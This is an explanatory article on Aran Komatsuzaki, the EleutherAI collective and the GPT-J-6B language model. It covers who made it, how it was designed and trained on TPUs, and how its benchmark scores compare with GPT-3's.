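# Aran Komatsuzaki, EleutherAI and the GPT-J-6B language model

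## Komatsuzaki's part in EleutherAI and in GPT-J

GPT-J-6B is a language model, a program that continues whatever text it receives. Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki released it in June 2021, free for anyone to download. The best-known language model at the time was GPT-3, which OpenAI had described in 2020. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 over the internet but did not release the model itself. Wang and Komatsuzaki had help from EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that had formed to build an open equivalent of GPT-3, and they used computing power that Google donated.

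A model like GPT-J processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, GPT-J assigns a probability to each of the 50,257 tokens that could come next. It generates text by picking one, adding it to the sequence and repeating the process. GPT-J has about six billion parameters, the numbers that determine these probabilities. Training gradually adjusts them to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the training text. According to the model card on Hugging Face's *GPT-J 6B* page, the most likely next token is often not the accurate one.

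A model's finished parameter values are stored in a file called the weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, study it or alter it, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. GPT-J is called an open-weight model because its weights are public. OpenAI's customers could send text to GPT-3 and get text back, but they never had its weights.

### EleutherAI before GPT-J

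Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI in July 2020 as a server on Discord, a chat platform, for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 033*, Leahy calls the collective "a glorified chat server" that began as a bit of a joke among friends. EleutherAI (2021) gives a similar account in a history of its first year. The discussion began on someone else's server. Leahy still had access to many TPUs, Google's chips for training neural networks, from earlier work on GPT-2, and nobody expected to get very far. The group first called itself LibreAI but soon changed its name to EleutherAI, from *eleutheria*, the ancient Greek word for liberty.

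The volunteers needed training code and training data. They started a project called GPT-Neo to write the code, building on a Google library that they found miserable to use. They had to create the dataset from scratch because OpenAI had not released the text used to train GPT-3.

The result was the Pile, a dataset of 825 GiB of English text from 22 sources (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, *The Pile*, 2021). About a quarter of it is filtered web pages. The rest includes biomedical papers, physics and mathematics preprints, court opinions, patents, computer code, books, film subtitles and emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. Most large models of the period had learned mainly from Common Crawl, a public archive of scraped web pages. Gao and colleagues thought a model would learn more from more varied text, and tested this by training models the size of GPT-2 on the Pile and on two versions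 of Common Crawl. The Pile models did better on every component of the Pile, as expected, since they had trained on that kind of text. They also did better on outside tests, which is stronger evidence that the varied text helped.

The paper went online on New Year's Day 2021. It has twelve authors, and neither Komatsuzaki nor Wang is among them.

EleutherAI then trained two GPT-Neo models, of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. It regarded them as practice for something far larger and, by its own account, forgot about them for several months. When it released the weights on 21 March 2021, the interest surprised the volunteers, and downloads passed 100,000 within months. In the release announcement, Black mentioned that "Ben Wang and co" were working on a new codebase in JAX, a Google programming library better suited to TPUs. Wang used that code to train GPT-J.

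### Komatsuzaki before GPT-J

In 2019 Komatsuzaki was a doctoral student in the School of Mathematics at the Georgia Institute of Technology, working on training language models more efficiently. Models of the time were trained for many epochs, or passes through the training data, with about 100 for OpenAI's first GPT and 40 for Google's BERT. Because collecting text costs little compared with training, Komatsuzaki (2019) proposed in *One Epoch Is All You Need* using the same amount of computation to train on a larger dataset, with each piece of text used once.

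The recipe is to enlarge the dataset until training never repeats a sample, drop regularization, and rebalance the size of the model against the amount of text. Regularization techniques keep a model from memorizing its data. Dropout, for example, switches off random parts of the network during training. A model trained on each sample only once has no chance to overfit to it, so these techniques only slow training down. The compute needed for training grows with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so one can hold that product fixed and look for the best ratio of tokens to parameters. Komatsuzaki compared the learning curves of three models, put the efficient range at 1.8 to 11.5 tokens per parameter, and settled on 5 as a rule of thumb.

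Komatsuzaki ran small experiments, training models of 18, 45 and 128 million parameters on sentences from news articles with a single graphics processor. One run of the 45-million-parameter model made ten passes through 45 million tokens, and another made one pass through 450 million. The second run matched the first run's best result in 20,000 steps instead of 65,000, a 3.3-fold speedup. The speedup was also 3.3-fold for the largest model and 1.9-fold for the smallest. Adding the size adjustment brought the total speedup to between 3.3-fold and 5.1-fold. Komatsuzaki guessed that models like BERT and GPT-2 might cost a tenth as much to train, but did not test this.

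GPT-J's training partly matches the 2019 paper's idea of making a single pass through the data. The model trained on 402 billion tokens, and one full pass through the Pile is about 395 billion by Gao and colleagues' figures, so GPT-J made almost exactly one pass. Even a single pass repeats some text, because the Pile gives extra weight to the sources its makers thought best and includes Wikipedia three times. In a later retrospective, EleutherAI puts a pass at only about 300 billion tokens for its next large model, GPT-NeoX-20B. On that count, GPT-J would have trained on about a third of the Pile twice. GPT-J did not follow the paper's rule of thumb of 5 tokens per parameter, since it trained on about 66. Komatsuzaki's release post for GPT-J does not mention the 2019 paper, so any direct influence is a guess.

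Later experience also qualified the rule in the paper's title. When GPT-NeoX-20B reached the end of the Pile, EleutherAI let it start a second epoch to see what would happen, and the model kept improving with no sign of overfitting. This suggests that a second epoch is worthwhile when fresh text has run out, but it does not refute the 2019 result, because there was no run on fresh text to compare it with. GPT-NeoX-20B finished at about 20 tokens per parameter, which EleutherAI later recognized as close to the optimum that the Google laboratory DeepMind published in 2022. By that standard, Komatsuzaki's ratio of 5 was too low for large models, though it came from models hundreds of times smaller that used whole words as tokens.

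The earliest dated evidence of Komatsuzaki's membership in EleutherAI is the September 2020 paper *Current Limitations of Language Models* (Komatsuzaki, 2020), which lists Georgia Tech and EleutherAI as affiliations. EleutherAI had been founded two months earlier. Komatsuzaki compares ways of getting more out of a fixed amount of computation and favours retrieval, where a model looks up relevant passages instead of storing everything in its parameters, though GPT-J does not use this method.

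Another argument from the paper does seem to have carried over to GPT-J. Many researchers in 2020 were looking for ways to reduce the computation needed for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others. Komatsuzaki thought this work had little left to gain, partly because the other layers already account for so much of the computation. The GPT-J release post gives a similar reason for leaving such methods out, which is that they would not have sped up training much at that scale. This similarity modestly supports Komatsuzaki's claim to have chosen the model's configuration.

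It is hard to establish what Komatsuzaki did at EleutherAI between that paper and the spring of 2021. Komatsuzaki's GitHub profile shows membership of the EleutherAI organization and a personal copy of the GPT-Neo code, but no dates for either. EleutherAI's history of its first year includes Komatsuzaki's name only in the web address of the release post. Komatsuzaki spends about three minutes of *Ep 12* of the podcast Unsupervised Learning discussing how the work on GPT-J started.

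### Who did what on GPT-J

Komatsuzaki's release post, published on a personal blog on 4 June 2021, contains the fullest statement of credit. According to Komatsuzaki, Wang wrote the code and the demonstration notebook, built part of the programming interface and ran the experiments. Komatsuzaki "proposed this project", designed the high-level plan and the configurations, wrote the post and advised Wang. Komatsuzaki also thanks EleutherAI for "general assistance" and Gao for testing the comparison models.

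Wang's code repository credits Komatsuzaki with a more modest role. Its README file, which survives in a copy on Ecosyste.ms' *Mesh Transformer JAX* page, includes Komatsuzaki in an alphabetical list of helpers, with thanks for "advice with experiment design and writing the blog posts". EleutherAI's model card has the same words. But according to the citation instructions in both, users of the weights should cite Wang and Komatsuzaki together, while users of the code should cite Wang alone.

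These accounts agree that Wang built and trained the model. They differ on how much Komatsuzaki's planning mattered, and each comes from someone with a stake in the answer. The README and the model card don't mention whose idea the project was. EleutherAI writes in its own history that "we decided to put the spare TPUs to use", which makes the idea sound like everyone's. Wang's own repository lists Komatsuzaki as a co-author of the weights, which suggests that Komatsuzaki was more than one helper among several. The only other evidence that Komatsuzaki proposed and planned GPT-J is Komatsuzaki's own statement.

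EleutherAI supplied the dataset, the testing software, and the community where Wang and Komatsuzaki worked, and Wang announced the model on its Discord server. Press coverage tended not to distinguish EleutherAI's contribution from theirs. InfoQ (2021), for example, credited a team of researchers from EleutherAI and mentioned Komatsuzaki as the developer who had announced the release.

Some accounts go further and credit the model to Connor Leahy, EleutherAI's best-known founder. The web page *Connor Leahy (EleutherAI/GPT-J) interview transcripts* introduces him as "the creator of GPT-J". Leahy helped write the Pile paper, but he appears in neither list of credits, even among the people thanked, so the description is wrong in any ordinary sense of "creator".

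### After GPT-J

*GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) lists Wang as an author but not Komatsuzaki. Wang and Gao joined OpenAI soon afterwards. Komatsuzaki co-wrote the 2021 paper on LAION-400M, an open dataset of 400 million captioned images, and finished a doctoral thesis, *Improving Foundation Models*, in 2024, according to the bibliography *Aran Komatsuzaki*.

EleutherAI nearly stalled in mid-2022. Several leaders had left for paid jobs, and the remaining members did most of their work elsewhere. Stella Biderman, a mathematician who had become one of EleutherAI's main organizers, set out to bring research back to the server and persuaded Komatsuzaki to run a project there called "improved T5". T5 is a 2019 Google model with an encoder-decoder design, in which one half of the network reads the input and the other half writes the output. GPT-J and GPT-3 have only the writing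 half. The project was meant to study how encoder-decoder models improve with size and how many of the newer techniques from GPT-style models would work on them.

Pile-T5 came out of this in 2024. Lintang Sutawika, Komatsuzaki and Colin Raffel, who had led the original T5 work, described it in a post on the EleutherAI blog. They retrained T5 on the Pile and replaced its tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, with the one from Meta's LLaMA models, because the old one lacked tokens that matter in computer code. They trained for 2 trillion tokens, twice as many as the original, and kept T5's training task, in which the model fills in stretches of missing text. The table gives average scores after fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests. T5-v1.1 is the most widely used earlier version.

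| Size | T5-v1.1 | Pile-T5 at 1 trillion tokens | Pile-T5 at 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 71.33 | 74.85 | 76.13 |
| Large | 81.11 | 79.18 | 79.67 |
| XL | 81.76 | 86.09 | 89.00 |
| XXL | 82.43 | 87.11 | 90.08 |

The XXL model had already made more than half of its gain by 1 trillion tokens, so longer training does not fully explain the improvement. The data and the tokenizer changed together, so it is impossible to tell from the scores which helped more. Pile-T5 was also better at describing computer code in words, at every size. The Large model is an outlier, and Sutawika, Komatsuzaki and Raffel suspect a bug in its training and advise caution in using it.

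The advantage shrank after they trained the models further to follow instructions, using a public collection of tasks called Flan. On the kinds of tasks in that collection, Pile-T5 XXL scored 69.21 and the old T5 scored 69.99. Google's instruction-trained model, Flan-T5, stayed slightly ahead overall, perhaps because Google had not released all of its fine-tuning data. The post does not say what each of the three contributed.

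Komatsuzaki's other known project of the period is less well documented. In a retrospective from early 2023, EleutherAI mentions "Aran's data collection for work based on Minerva", a Google language model for mathematical and scientific problems, among the small communities its members had started. EleutherAI does not say there what Komatsuzaki collected or whether it led to a model.

In the same retrospective, EleutherAI announced that it would become a non-profit research institute, since few people could keep up frontier research on top of a full-time job. Leahy and Black stepped down to focus on Conjecture, their AI safety company, and Biderman took over with two colleagues. In 2026 the institute has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. It builds openly licensed datasets and research tools, studies how models learn, and works on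 safeguards for open-weight models that remain effective after fine-tuning. Training large models is no longer its main activity. It still runs mainly through its public Discord server.

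## How GPT-J-6B was designed and trained

GPT-J is a transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-3 and most other large language models. Its design closely follows the version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. Wang and Komatsuzaki made four main changes, two of them to speed up training.

### From text to the next token

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. GPT-J first looks up each input token in a table that holds a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The vectors then pass through 28 layers, each of which adds something to every vector. To predict the next token, the model multiplies the last vector by a second table, which gives one score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. GPT-J can take in at most 2,048 tokens at a time, a limit called its context length.

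Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block moves information between tokens. It computes three shorter vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens by taking dot products (multiplying matching entries and adding the results). Softmax turns these dot products into weights, and the output for the token is the weighted average of the values. In "the badger dug because it was hungry", for example, the query for "it" might match the key for "badger", so information about the badger flows to "it". Each layer of GPT-J has 16 attention heads that do this in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values of 256 numbers.

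The feed-forward block works on each token separately. It expands the token's vector from 4,096 numbers to 16,384, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and shrinks the result back to 4,096.

The number of parameters follows from these dimensions. Attention uses four matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, three to make the queries, keys and values and one to combine the output of the heads. The feed-forward block uses two matrices of 4,096 × 16,384, each as large as four of the attention matrices. That makes 12 × 4,096², or about 201 million parameters per layer, and 5.64 billion for 28 layers. The two vocabulary tables add 0.41 billion, for a total of 6.05 billion. The model card on Hugging Face lists 6,053,381,344, which is slightly higher because this estimate leaves out small items, such as the constants a layer adds after some multiplications.

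### Changes to attention

GPT-J's heads are twice as wide as those of GPT-3 at a comparable size. Komatsuzaki reports that this made training noticeably faster with minimal loss of performance, but does not explain why. One likely reason is that every head produces its own table of weights, with an entry for each pair of tokens. Sixteen wide heads need as many multiplications as 32 narrow ones but produce only half as many tables.

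GPT-J also drops GPT-3's sparse attention. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes alternating between dense layers, where a token can draw on all earlier tokens, and sparse layers, where it can draw only on a limited band of them. GPT-J uses the simpler dense attention in every layer. Komatsuzaki's view was that sparse attention would have added little speed, and a rough count supports this. With a context of 2,048 tokens and a width of 4,096, comparing tokens and averaging their values takes at most a twelfth as much arithmetic as the matrix multiplications in the same layer, so making half the layers sparse could have saved at most about 4% of the computation.

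Attention also needs a way to account for word order, since the dot product of a query and a key does not depend on the tokens' positions. GPT-3 learns a vector for each position in the context and adds it to the token's vector. GPT-J instead uses rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows with the token's position. Jianlin Su had introduced this method in Chinese-language blog posts and a preprint earlier in 2021.

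Take two entries of a query, q₁ and q₂, as the coordinates of a point in a plane. For a token at position m, rotary encoding turns this point by the angle mθ, where θ is a fixed step:

q₁′ = q₁ cos(mθ) − q₂ sin(mθ)

q₂′ = q₁ sin(mθ) + q₂ cos(mθ)

The corresponding pair in the key of a token at position n turns by nθ. The dot product of the two pairs equals the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. Rotation keeps the lengths the same and changes the angle by (m − n)θ. Position therefore affects the dot product only through the distance between the tokens, so its effect is the same for tokens 7 and 10 as for tokens 1,007 and 1,010.

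GPT-J rotates only 64 of the 256 dimensions in each head, as 32 pairs, each with its own θ. Under the formula in Wang's code, the fastest pair turns by one radian, or about 57 degrees, per token, while the slowest turns by less than 16 degrees over the entire context. The fast pairs help distinguish nearby tokens, and the slow ones help represent longer distances. The other 192 dimensions stay unrotated, so a match there counts equally at any distance. According to Black and colleagues, early experiments suggested that rotating a quarter of the dimensions gave the best balance between performance and speed.

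The evidence for rotary encoding itself comes from a blog post that Wang co-wrote. EleutherAI used Wang's code to train models of about 1.4 billion parameters on the Pile with different position methods, and compared their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. After about 8 billion tokens, the loss was 2.173 with rotary encoding, 2.223 with T5's method and 2.240 with learned positions like those of GPT-3. Training also progressed about 30% faster with rotary encoding than with learned positions. These runs were only a fiftieth as long as GPT-J's, and the advantage might have shrunk with more training. But in a much smaller model it persisted after 30 billion tokens, with a loss of 2.759 against 2.809. The extra computation for the rotations slowed training by only 1% to 3%, so even a small improvement in loss justified using them.

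### Splitting the model across TPU cores

GPT-J was too large to train on a single TPU core. The training algorithm stores extra numbers for each parameter to track recent adjustments, and the complete file with these numbers is 61 GB. Wang's Mesh Transformer JAX therefore divides every layer among several cores. It closely follows a scheme that Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues at Nvidia devised for graphics processors in *Megatron-LM* (2019). According to the README copied on Ecosyste.ms, the scheme also suits TPUs because a fast grid of connections links them.

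GPT-J's saved training files come in eight pieces, which suggests that the cores worked in groups of eight. In such a group, each core handles two of the 16 attention heads and 2,048 of the 16,384 intermediate numbers in the feed-forward block. A core can compute the weighted averages for its own heads without data from the others. It can also apply the nonlinear function to its own intermediate numbers, because the function acts on each number separately. But the output of the attention or feed-forward block is a sum over all the heads or all the intermediate numbers, and each core has only part of that sum. The cores have to exchange their parts and add them up, an operation called an all-reduce.

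The vocabulary tables have 50,400 rows, although the tokenizer uses only 50,257. The division into eight probably also explains this, since 50,400 is divisible by eight.

In an ordinary transformer layer, the feed-forward block starts from the result of the attention block:

y = x + Attention(Norm₁(x))

output = y + FeedForward(Norm₂(y))

Here x is the vector that enters the layer, and Norm is a step that rescales a vector to a standard range. The cores must complete one all-reduce to get y and another to get the output. GPT-J runs the two blocks in parallel on the same input:

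output = x + Attention(Norm(x)) + FeedForward(Norm(x))

Each core can now add its part of the attention result to its part of the feed-forward result, and a single all-reduce completes both sums. The same saving applies when training runs backwards through the layers to work out how to adjust the parameters, so the number of all-reduces per layer falls from four to two. Black and colleagues report that this let Mesh Transformer JAX process 15% more tokens per second.

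The drawback is that the feed-forward block can no longer use the output of the attention block in the same layer. Black and colleagues report comparable loss early in training, which leaves open whether a difference would appear in a long run. Other researchers had warned that parallel layers hurt models with fewer than 6 billion parameters, but *Pythia*, a later paper by Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), offers some reassurance. The Pythia models, built for studying how language models learn, have parallel layers at every size from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They performed about as well as Meta's OPT models of the same sizes, which have ordinary layers. The two families differ in other ways, including their training data, so this comparison could miss a small drop in performance.

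Wang also adapted the random initial weights. In the matrices that produce the feed-forward output, their scale is 2/(L√d), where L is the number of layers and d is the width. For GPT-J, that is about 0.001. The small scale keeps the vectors from growing too large as 28 layers add to them, and the factor of 2 accounts for the parallel arrangement.

GPT-J was trained on a v3-256, a group of 256 linked TPU cores. If eight cores held one copy of the model, there were 32 copies, each processing different text. The model card lists 402 billion tokens over 383,500 steps, or about 1.05 million tokens per step. Each step therefore covered 512 sequences of full context length, so each copy would have processed 16 sequences before the results were combined to update the parameters.

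### The code and the computing power

EleutherAI had already split models across TPU cores for GPT-Neo, using a Google library called Mesh TensorFlow. Shoeybi and colleagues had avoided this library because it required rewriting the model and relied on a special compiler that was still under development. But when the EleutherAI volunteers started, they could use their TPUs only through TensorFlow, Google's older machine learning software, and models of the size they wanted also required Mesh TensorFlow. In an account of its history, EleutherAI calls the TensorFlow documentation a "kafkaesque nightmare". Black complained that two functions for renaming dimensions had similar names but did different things. One volunteer found that a crash went away if the program loaded a certain library first.

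By 2021 JAX had become a practical alternative. Its xmap function let Wang write the model in ordinary numerical code and specify which dimensions to divide among the cores. EleutherAI recalls that getting the TPUs to work took much less time than before. Komatsuzaki wrote that GPT-J had needed far fewer hours of work than other large models, but gave no figures. But GPT-J's original code works only with JAX version 0.2.12, and according to the README, other versions will produce "cryptic xmap errors".

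Google supplied the computing power through its TPU Research Cloud, which gives researchers free use of TPUs. EleutherAI had TPUs to spare in 2021 because its main project, GPT-NeoX, had moved to graphics processors. CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, had promised to provide the processors, but a worldwide shortage delayed them. Google's engineers also gave the GPT-J project early access to a service that let users run their own code on the machines attached to the TPUs. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, thank the TPU Research Cloud for supporting the collective as a whole. Google said so little about its role that Clark (2021), in *Import AI 253*, called it "quite mysterious".

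### Checking the training figures

Training a model takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations (FLOPs). For each token, every parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when training calculates how to adjust the parameters. For GPT-J, 6 × 6.05 billion × 402 billion is about 1.5 × 10²² FLOPs, which matches the figure on the model card. The card lists 1.2 × 10²² for the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, GPT-J's closest counterpart. GPT-J took about a quarter more computation, despite being smaller, because it trained on more text.

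Komatsuzaki gives a training speed of 151,000 tokens a second. At that speed, each step would take about seven seconds and all 402 billion tokens about 31 days. The reported training time was "roughly five weeks", or about 35 days. Interruptions, restarts and pauses to save or test the model could easily account for the difference.

The 256 cores had a theoretical maximum of 13.4 petaFLOPs (13.4 × 10¹⁵ operations) per second. In the release post, Komatsuzaki reports that training reached 5.4 petaFLOPs per second, or 40% of the maximum, by the method in the GPT-3 paper, and 8.1, or 60%, when counting everything the chips did. Multiplying 6 × 6.05 billion parameters by 151,000 tokens per second gives 5.5 petaFLOPs per second, close to the lower figure.

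The higher figure includes work that the simple formula leaves out. Running backwards through the network requires the intermediate results of the forward run. Gradient checkpointing saves memory by storing only some of these results and recomputing the rest. This adds roughly one more forward run, which raises the factor in the formula from 6 to 8 and the result to 7.3 petaFLOPs per second. Adding a twelfth for the comparisons between tokens brings it to 7.9, close to the reported 8.1.

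Both figures are therefore plausible, but the lower one is a better measure of how fast the model learned, since recomputing the same results doesn't train it further. Even 40% was good for the time. Shoeybi and colleagues reached 15.1 petaFLOPs per second on 512 graphics processors, about 23% of the maximum implied by their figures, though they may have counted operations differently.

Komatsuzaki also claims that GPT-J trained about 125% more efficiently than GPT-Neo 2.7B. On the same hardware, GPT-Neo processed 148,000 tokens a second, nearly the same as GPT-J, but GPT-J has more than twice as many parameters. Multiplying parameters by tokens per second gives a ratio of about 2.3, in line with the claim. The gain can't be attributed to JAX alone, because the models also differed in their attention heads and the arrangement of their layers, and larger matrices tend to keep chips busier.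 Only the 15% gain from parallel layers was measured separately.

EleutherAI's count of about 300 billion tokens for the Pile is too low for GPT-J. Biderman and colleagues use that count in one place but give a more exact 334 billion in another, measured with the GPT-NeoX-20B tokenizer. Black and colleagues found in an earlier draft of their paper that this tokenizer produces about 10% fewer tokens for the Pile than the GPT-2 tokenizer, which GPT-J uses. With GPT-J's tokenizer, the Pile would therefore be about 373 billion tokens, much closer to the 395 billion calculated from Gao and colleagues' figures. Without the extra copies of favoured sources, the Pile has about 260 billion tokens, so GPT-J was trained on the average passage about one and a half times.

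### What later models kept

Black and colleagues describe the design of GPT-NeoX-20B as almost identical to GPT-J's. They kept dense attention, parallel layers, Wang's starting values and rotary encoding on a quarter of the dimensions. They also meant to keep the single normalization step, but a mistake in the code gave each block its own. They noticed too late to restart training, and small experiments later showed no difference in performance. They gave GPT-NeoX-20B a new tokenizer, which encodes computer code in fewer tokens.

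EleutherAI's later GPT-NeoX-20B has narrower attention heads than GPT-J, although the model is wider overall. The Pythia model closest to GPT-J in size also went back to the narrower head width of GPT-3.

| Model | Layers | Width | Heads per layer | Width of each head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 28 | 4,096 | 16 | 256 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 44 | 6,144 | 64 | 96 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 128 |

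Biderman and colleagues credit Wang and Komatsuzaki with introducing parallel layers and list Google's PaLM, a much larger model from 2022, among the models that adopted them. They wrote in 2023 that the technique was becoming widely used for the largest models. GPT-J may have received less credit than it deserved because its makers never published a paper on it. Black and colleagues described their own model by comparison with GPT-3 because GPT-J had no paper.

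Rotary encoding has become standard. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a core component of modern transformers for language, images and 3D data. Su invented it, but GPT-J was an early large model to use it, and EleutherAI's blog post helped make it known outside China.

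## How GPT-J-6B compared with GPT-3

In the release post, Komatsuzaki claimed that GPT-J was "roughly on par" with the GPT-3 model of comparable size, and that no publicly available transformer language model did better on a range of tasks. The evidence was a table of results on four English-language zero-shot tests, in which a model gets no worked examples and no special training for the task.

### What the tests ask

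LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage from a novel. In *The LAMBADA dataset*, Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016) kept a passage only if two readers in a row guessed the word from the full text and ten others, with three guesses each, all failed to guess it from the last sentence alone. About one passage in 25 qualified. In one of them, Julia reassures a man that he just has to click the shutter. He nods and takes the "camera", which is the word to be guessed. None of the models they tested got even 1% of the passages right.

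The other three tests are multiple choice. The testing program calculates the probability the model assigns to each option and counts the most probable one as the model's choice, rather than having the model write an answer.

Winogrande tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. In "the sofa did not fit through the door because it was too narrow", "it" means the door, but if "narrow" were changed to "wide", "it" would mean the sofa. HellaSwag asks for the most likely continuation of a story or a set of instructions. After loosening the nuts on a flat tyre, for example, a man is more likely to lift off the wheel than to start painting it. PIQA tests everyday physical knowledge, such as whether to oil the hinges or the handle of a squeaking door. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, people score 94.0% on Winogrande and 95.6% on HellaSwag, whose makers picked questions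 that are easy for people but hard for language models.

LAMBADA also gives a second measure, perplexity. Accuracy depends only on whether the model's top guess was right, while perplexity depends on how much probability it gave to the right word:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of passages and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct last word of passage i. A lower perplexity is better. If a model gives one correct word a probability of 1/2 and another 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if each correct word had been one of four equally likely words.

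### The scores

The table gives accuracies in percent from the model card on Hugging Face, with averages added. Curie is a mid-sized GPT-3 model that OpenAI sold access to.

| Model | LAMBADA | Winogrande | HellaSwag | PIQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 69.7 | 65.3 | 66.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 70.3 | 64.5 | 67.4 | 78.0 | 70.1 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 69.3 | 65.6 | 68.5 | 77.9 | 70.3 |
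| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 62.2 | 56.5 | 55.8 | 73.0 | 61.9 |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 67.1 | 62.3 | 62.8 | 75.6 | 67.0 |
| GPT-3 175B | 76.2 | 70.2 | 78.9 | 81.0 | 76.6 |

Random guessing would score about 0% on LAMBADA, 25% on HellaSwag, which has four options, and 50% on Winogrande and PIQA, which have two. The model card mistakenly lists 25% for PIQA.

"Roughly on par" is a fair description. GPT-J scored lower than GPT-3 6.7B on three tests and higher on one, and its average was 0.7 points lower. Their perplexities on LAMBADA were nearly identical, at 3.99 and 4.00. GPT-J led by about 10 of 1,267 questions on Winogrande, and trailed by about 30 of 5,153 on LAMBADA and about 30 of 1,838 on PIQA. A different selection of questions could easily have reversed any of these three results. GPT-J also trailed by about 130 of 10,042 questions on HellaSwag, which is harder to attribute to chance.

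Komatsuzaki also wrote that GPT-J came closer to its GPT-3 counterpart than the GPT-Neo models had to theirs. The table supports this, since GPT-Neo 2.7B was five points behind GPT-3 2.7B. GPT-Neo had also trained on the Pile and had used about 40% more computation than its counterpart, so neither the data nor extra computation explains why GPT-J came closer. Its design changes, such as rotary encoding, probably helped, but nobody tested each change at full scale.

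GPT-J also used about a quarter more training compute than GPT-3 6.7B. GPT-3 13B, the next model up, used nearly twice as much compute as the 6.7B model and averaged 72.5. On that trend, a quarter more compute adds about 0.8 points, which would put GPT-J about 1.5 points behind a GPT-3 model trained with the same compute.

GPT-J was comparable only to GPT-3 models of similar size. The best-known GPT-3 model had 175 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much compute to train. It scored seven points higher on average across benchmarks, and nearly 13 points higher on HellaSwag. InfoQ called GPT-J a "GPT-3 Clone" in its headline, but explained in the article which size of GPT-3 it matched.

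### How comparable the figures are

The scores for GPT-J, GPT-Neo and Curie come from EleutherAI's evaluation harness, a program that gives different models the same test questions and scores the results. For the comparison models, Gao used the weights where they were public and OpenAI's paid service where they were not. The scores for GPT-3 models with a stated number of parameters come from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. According to the model card, the two sets of scores might not be directly comparable because of differences in code and how the questions are framed.

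Such details affect scores even on multiple-choice tests. Every extra token lowers the probability of an answer, so a long answer looks less likely than a short one unless the tester corrects for length. OpenAI usually did this by comparing the average probability per token, but used a different correction for some tests.

Curie is easier to compare with GPT-J because Gao tested it with the same program. GPT-J scored slightly higher than Curie on LAMBADA and lower on the other three tests, and its average over all four was 0.9 points lower. But Curie may have changed over time. In a blog post about the sizes of OpenAI's models, EleutherAI gives Curie's LAMBADA score as 68.5%, not 69.3%, and says OpenAI was probably constantly fine-tuning the models it sold. Davinci, the largest model on sale, has a Winogrande score of 70.2% in the blog post and 72% on the model card. These differences are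 as large as most of the gaps between GPT-J and its rivals.

The blog post is also the source of the belief that Curie had about 6.7 billion parameters. OpenAI had not disclosed the sizes of the four models it sold, so EleutherAI ran them through the harness and looked for the closest match in the GPT-3 paper. Curie's perplexity on LAMBADA was 4.00, the same as the published figure for GPT-3 6.7B, compared with 4.60 for the 2.7B model and 3.56 for the 13B model. Curie's accuracies were also within two points of the 6.7B model's on every test. EleutherAI called this "pretty suggestive" but not "ironclad". GPT-J performed about as well as both Curie and GPT-3 6.7B, but if the inference is right, the table's rows for those two are measurements of much the same model.

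Some of the test questions may also have been in the training data. OpenAI tried to remove them before training GPT-3, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. OpenAI checked how the largest model did on questions that didn't overlap with the training text. On LAMBADA, 43% of the passages overlapped, but the score on the rest was within half a point of the full score. On PIQA, 29% overlapped, and the score on the rest was three points lower. A model one twenty-fifth the size, about as big as GPT-J, showed a similar drop, although it had much less capacity to memorize. OpenAI therefore suspected that the overlapping questions were easier. HellaSwag and Winogrande had almost no overlap.

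EleutherAI did not remove any test questions from the Pile, and the model card mentions the risk of contamination without estimating its effect. LAMBADA is the benchmark most at risk, because its passages come from a collection of unpublished novels called the Book Corpus. Black and colleagues list BookCorpus2, an expanded version, as part of the Pile, so GPT-J was probably trained on some of the test passages. This can't have helped much on its own, since GPT-Neo was trained on the same books and still scored five points lower on LAMBADA than GPT-3 2.7B.

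### The best public model?

GPT-J clearly outperformed the GPT-Neo models and GPT-2, which averaged 58.1 on the four tests. Komatsuzaki's second claim is harder to confirm because the model card lists Megatron-11B, a public model with almost twice as many parameters as GPT-J, without any scores. According to a footnote, EleutherAI did not test Megatron-11B because its makers had published no comparable results and several attempts to run the released weights had failed to reproduce the expected quality.

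Phang and colleagues later wrote that Megatron-11B "severely underperformed even much smaller models". They were writing for EleutherAI and give no figures, but their account fits the failed attempts. There is also some reason to think that GPT-J would have compared well with a working copy. Megatron-11B was trained with about a third less compute than GPT-J and on a fifth as much text. Nvidia reported that its unreleased Megatron-8.3B, trained with somewhat less compute again, scored 66.5% on LAMBADA, three percentage points below GPT-J. Komatsuzaki's claim was therefore probably true of models that people could use, but the table doesn't prove it.

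Black and colleagues also count PanGu-α, a 13-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Huawei, among the public models larger than GPT-2. It was built for Chinese, so English tests could not settle whether it or GPT-J was better. In February 2022, EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B, which was stronger than GPT-J.

### Sample outputs

Komatsuzaki's post also includes texts generated by GPT-J that he found interesting. They illustrate what the model could do, but they don't help with the comparison because the post shows no GPT-3 outputs alongside them.

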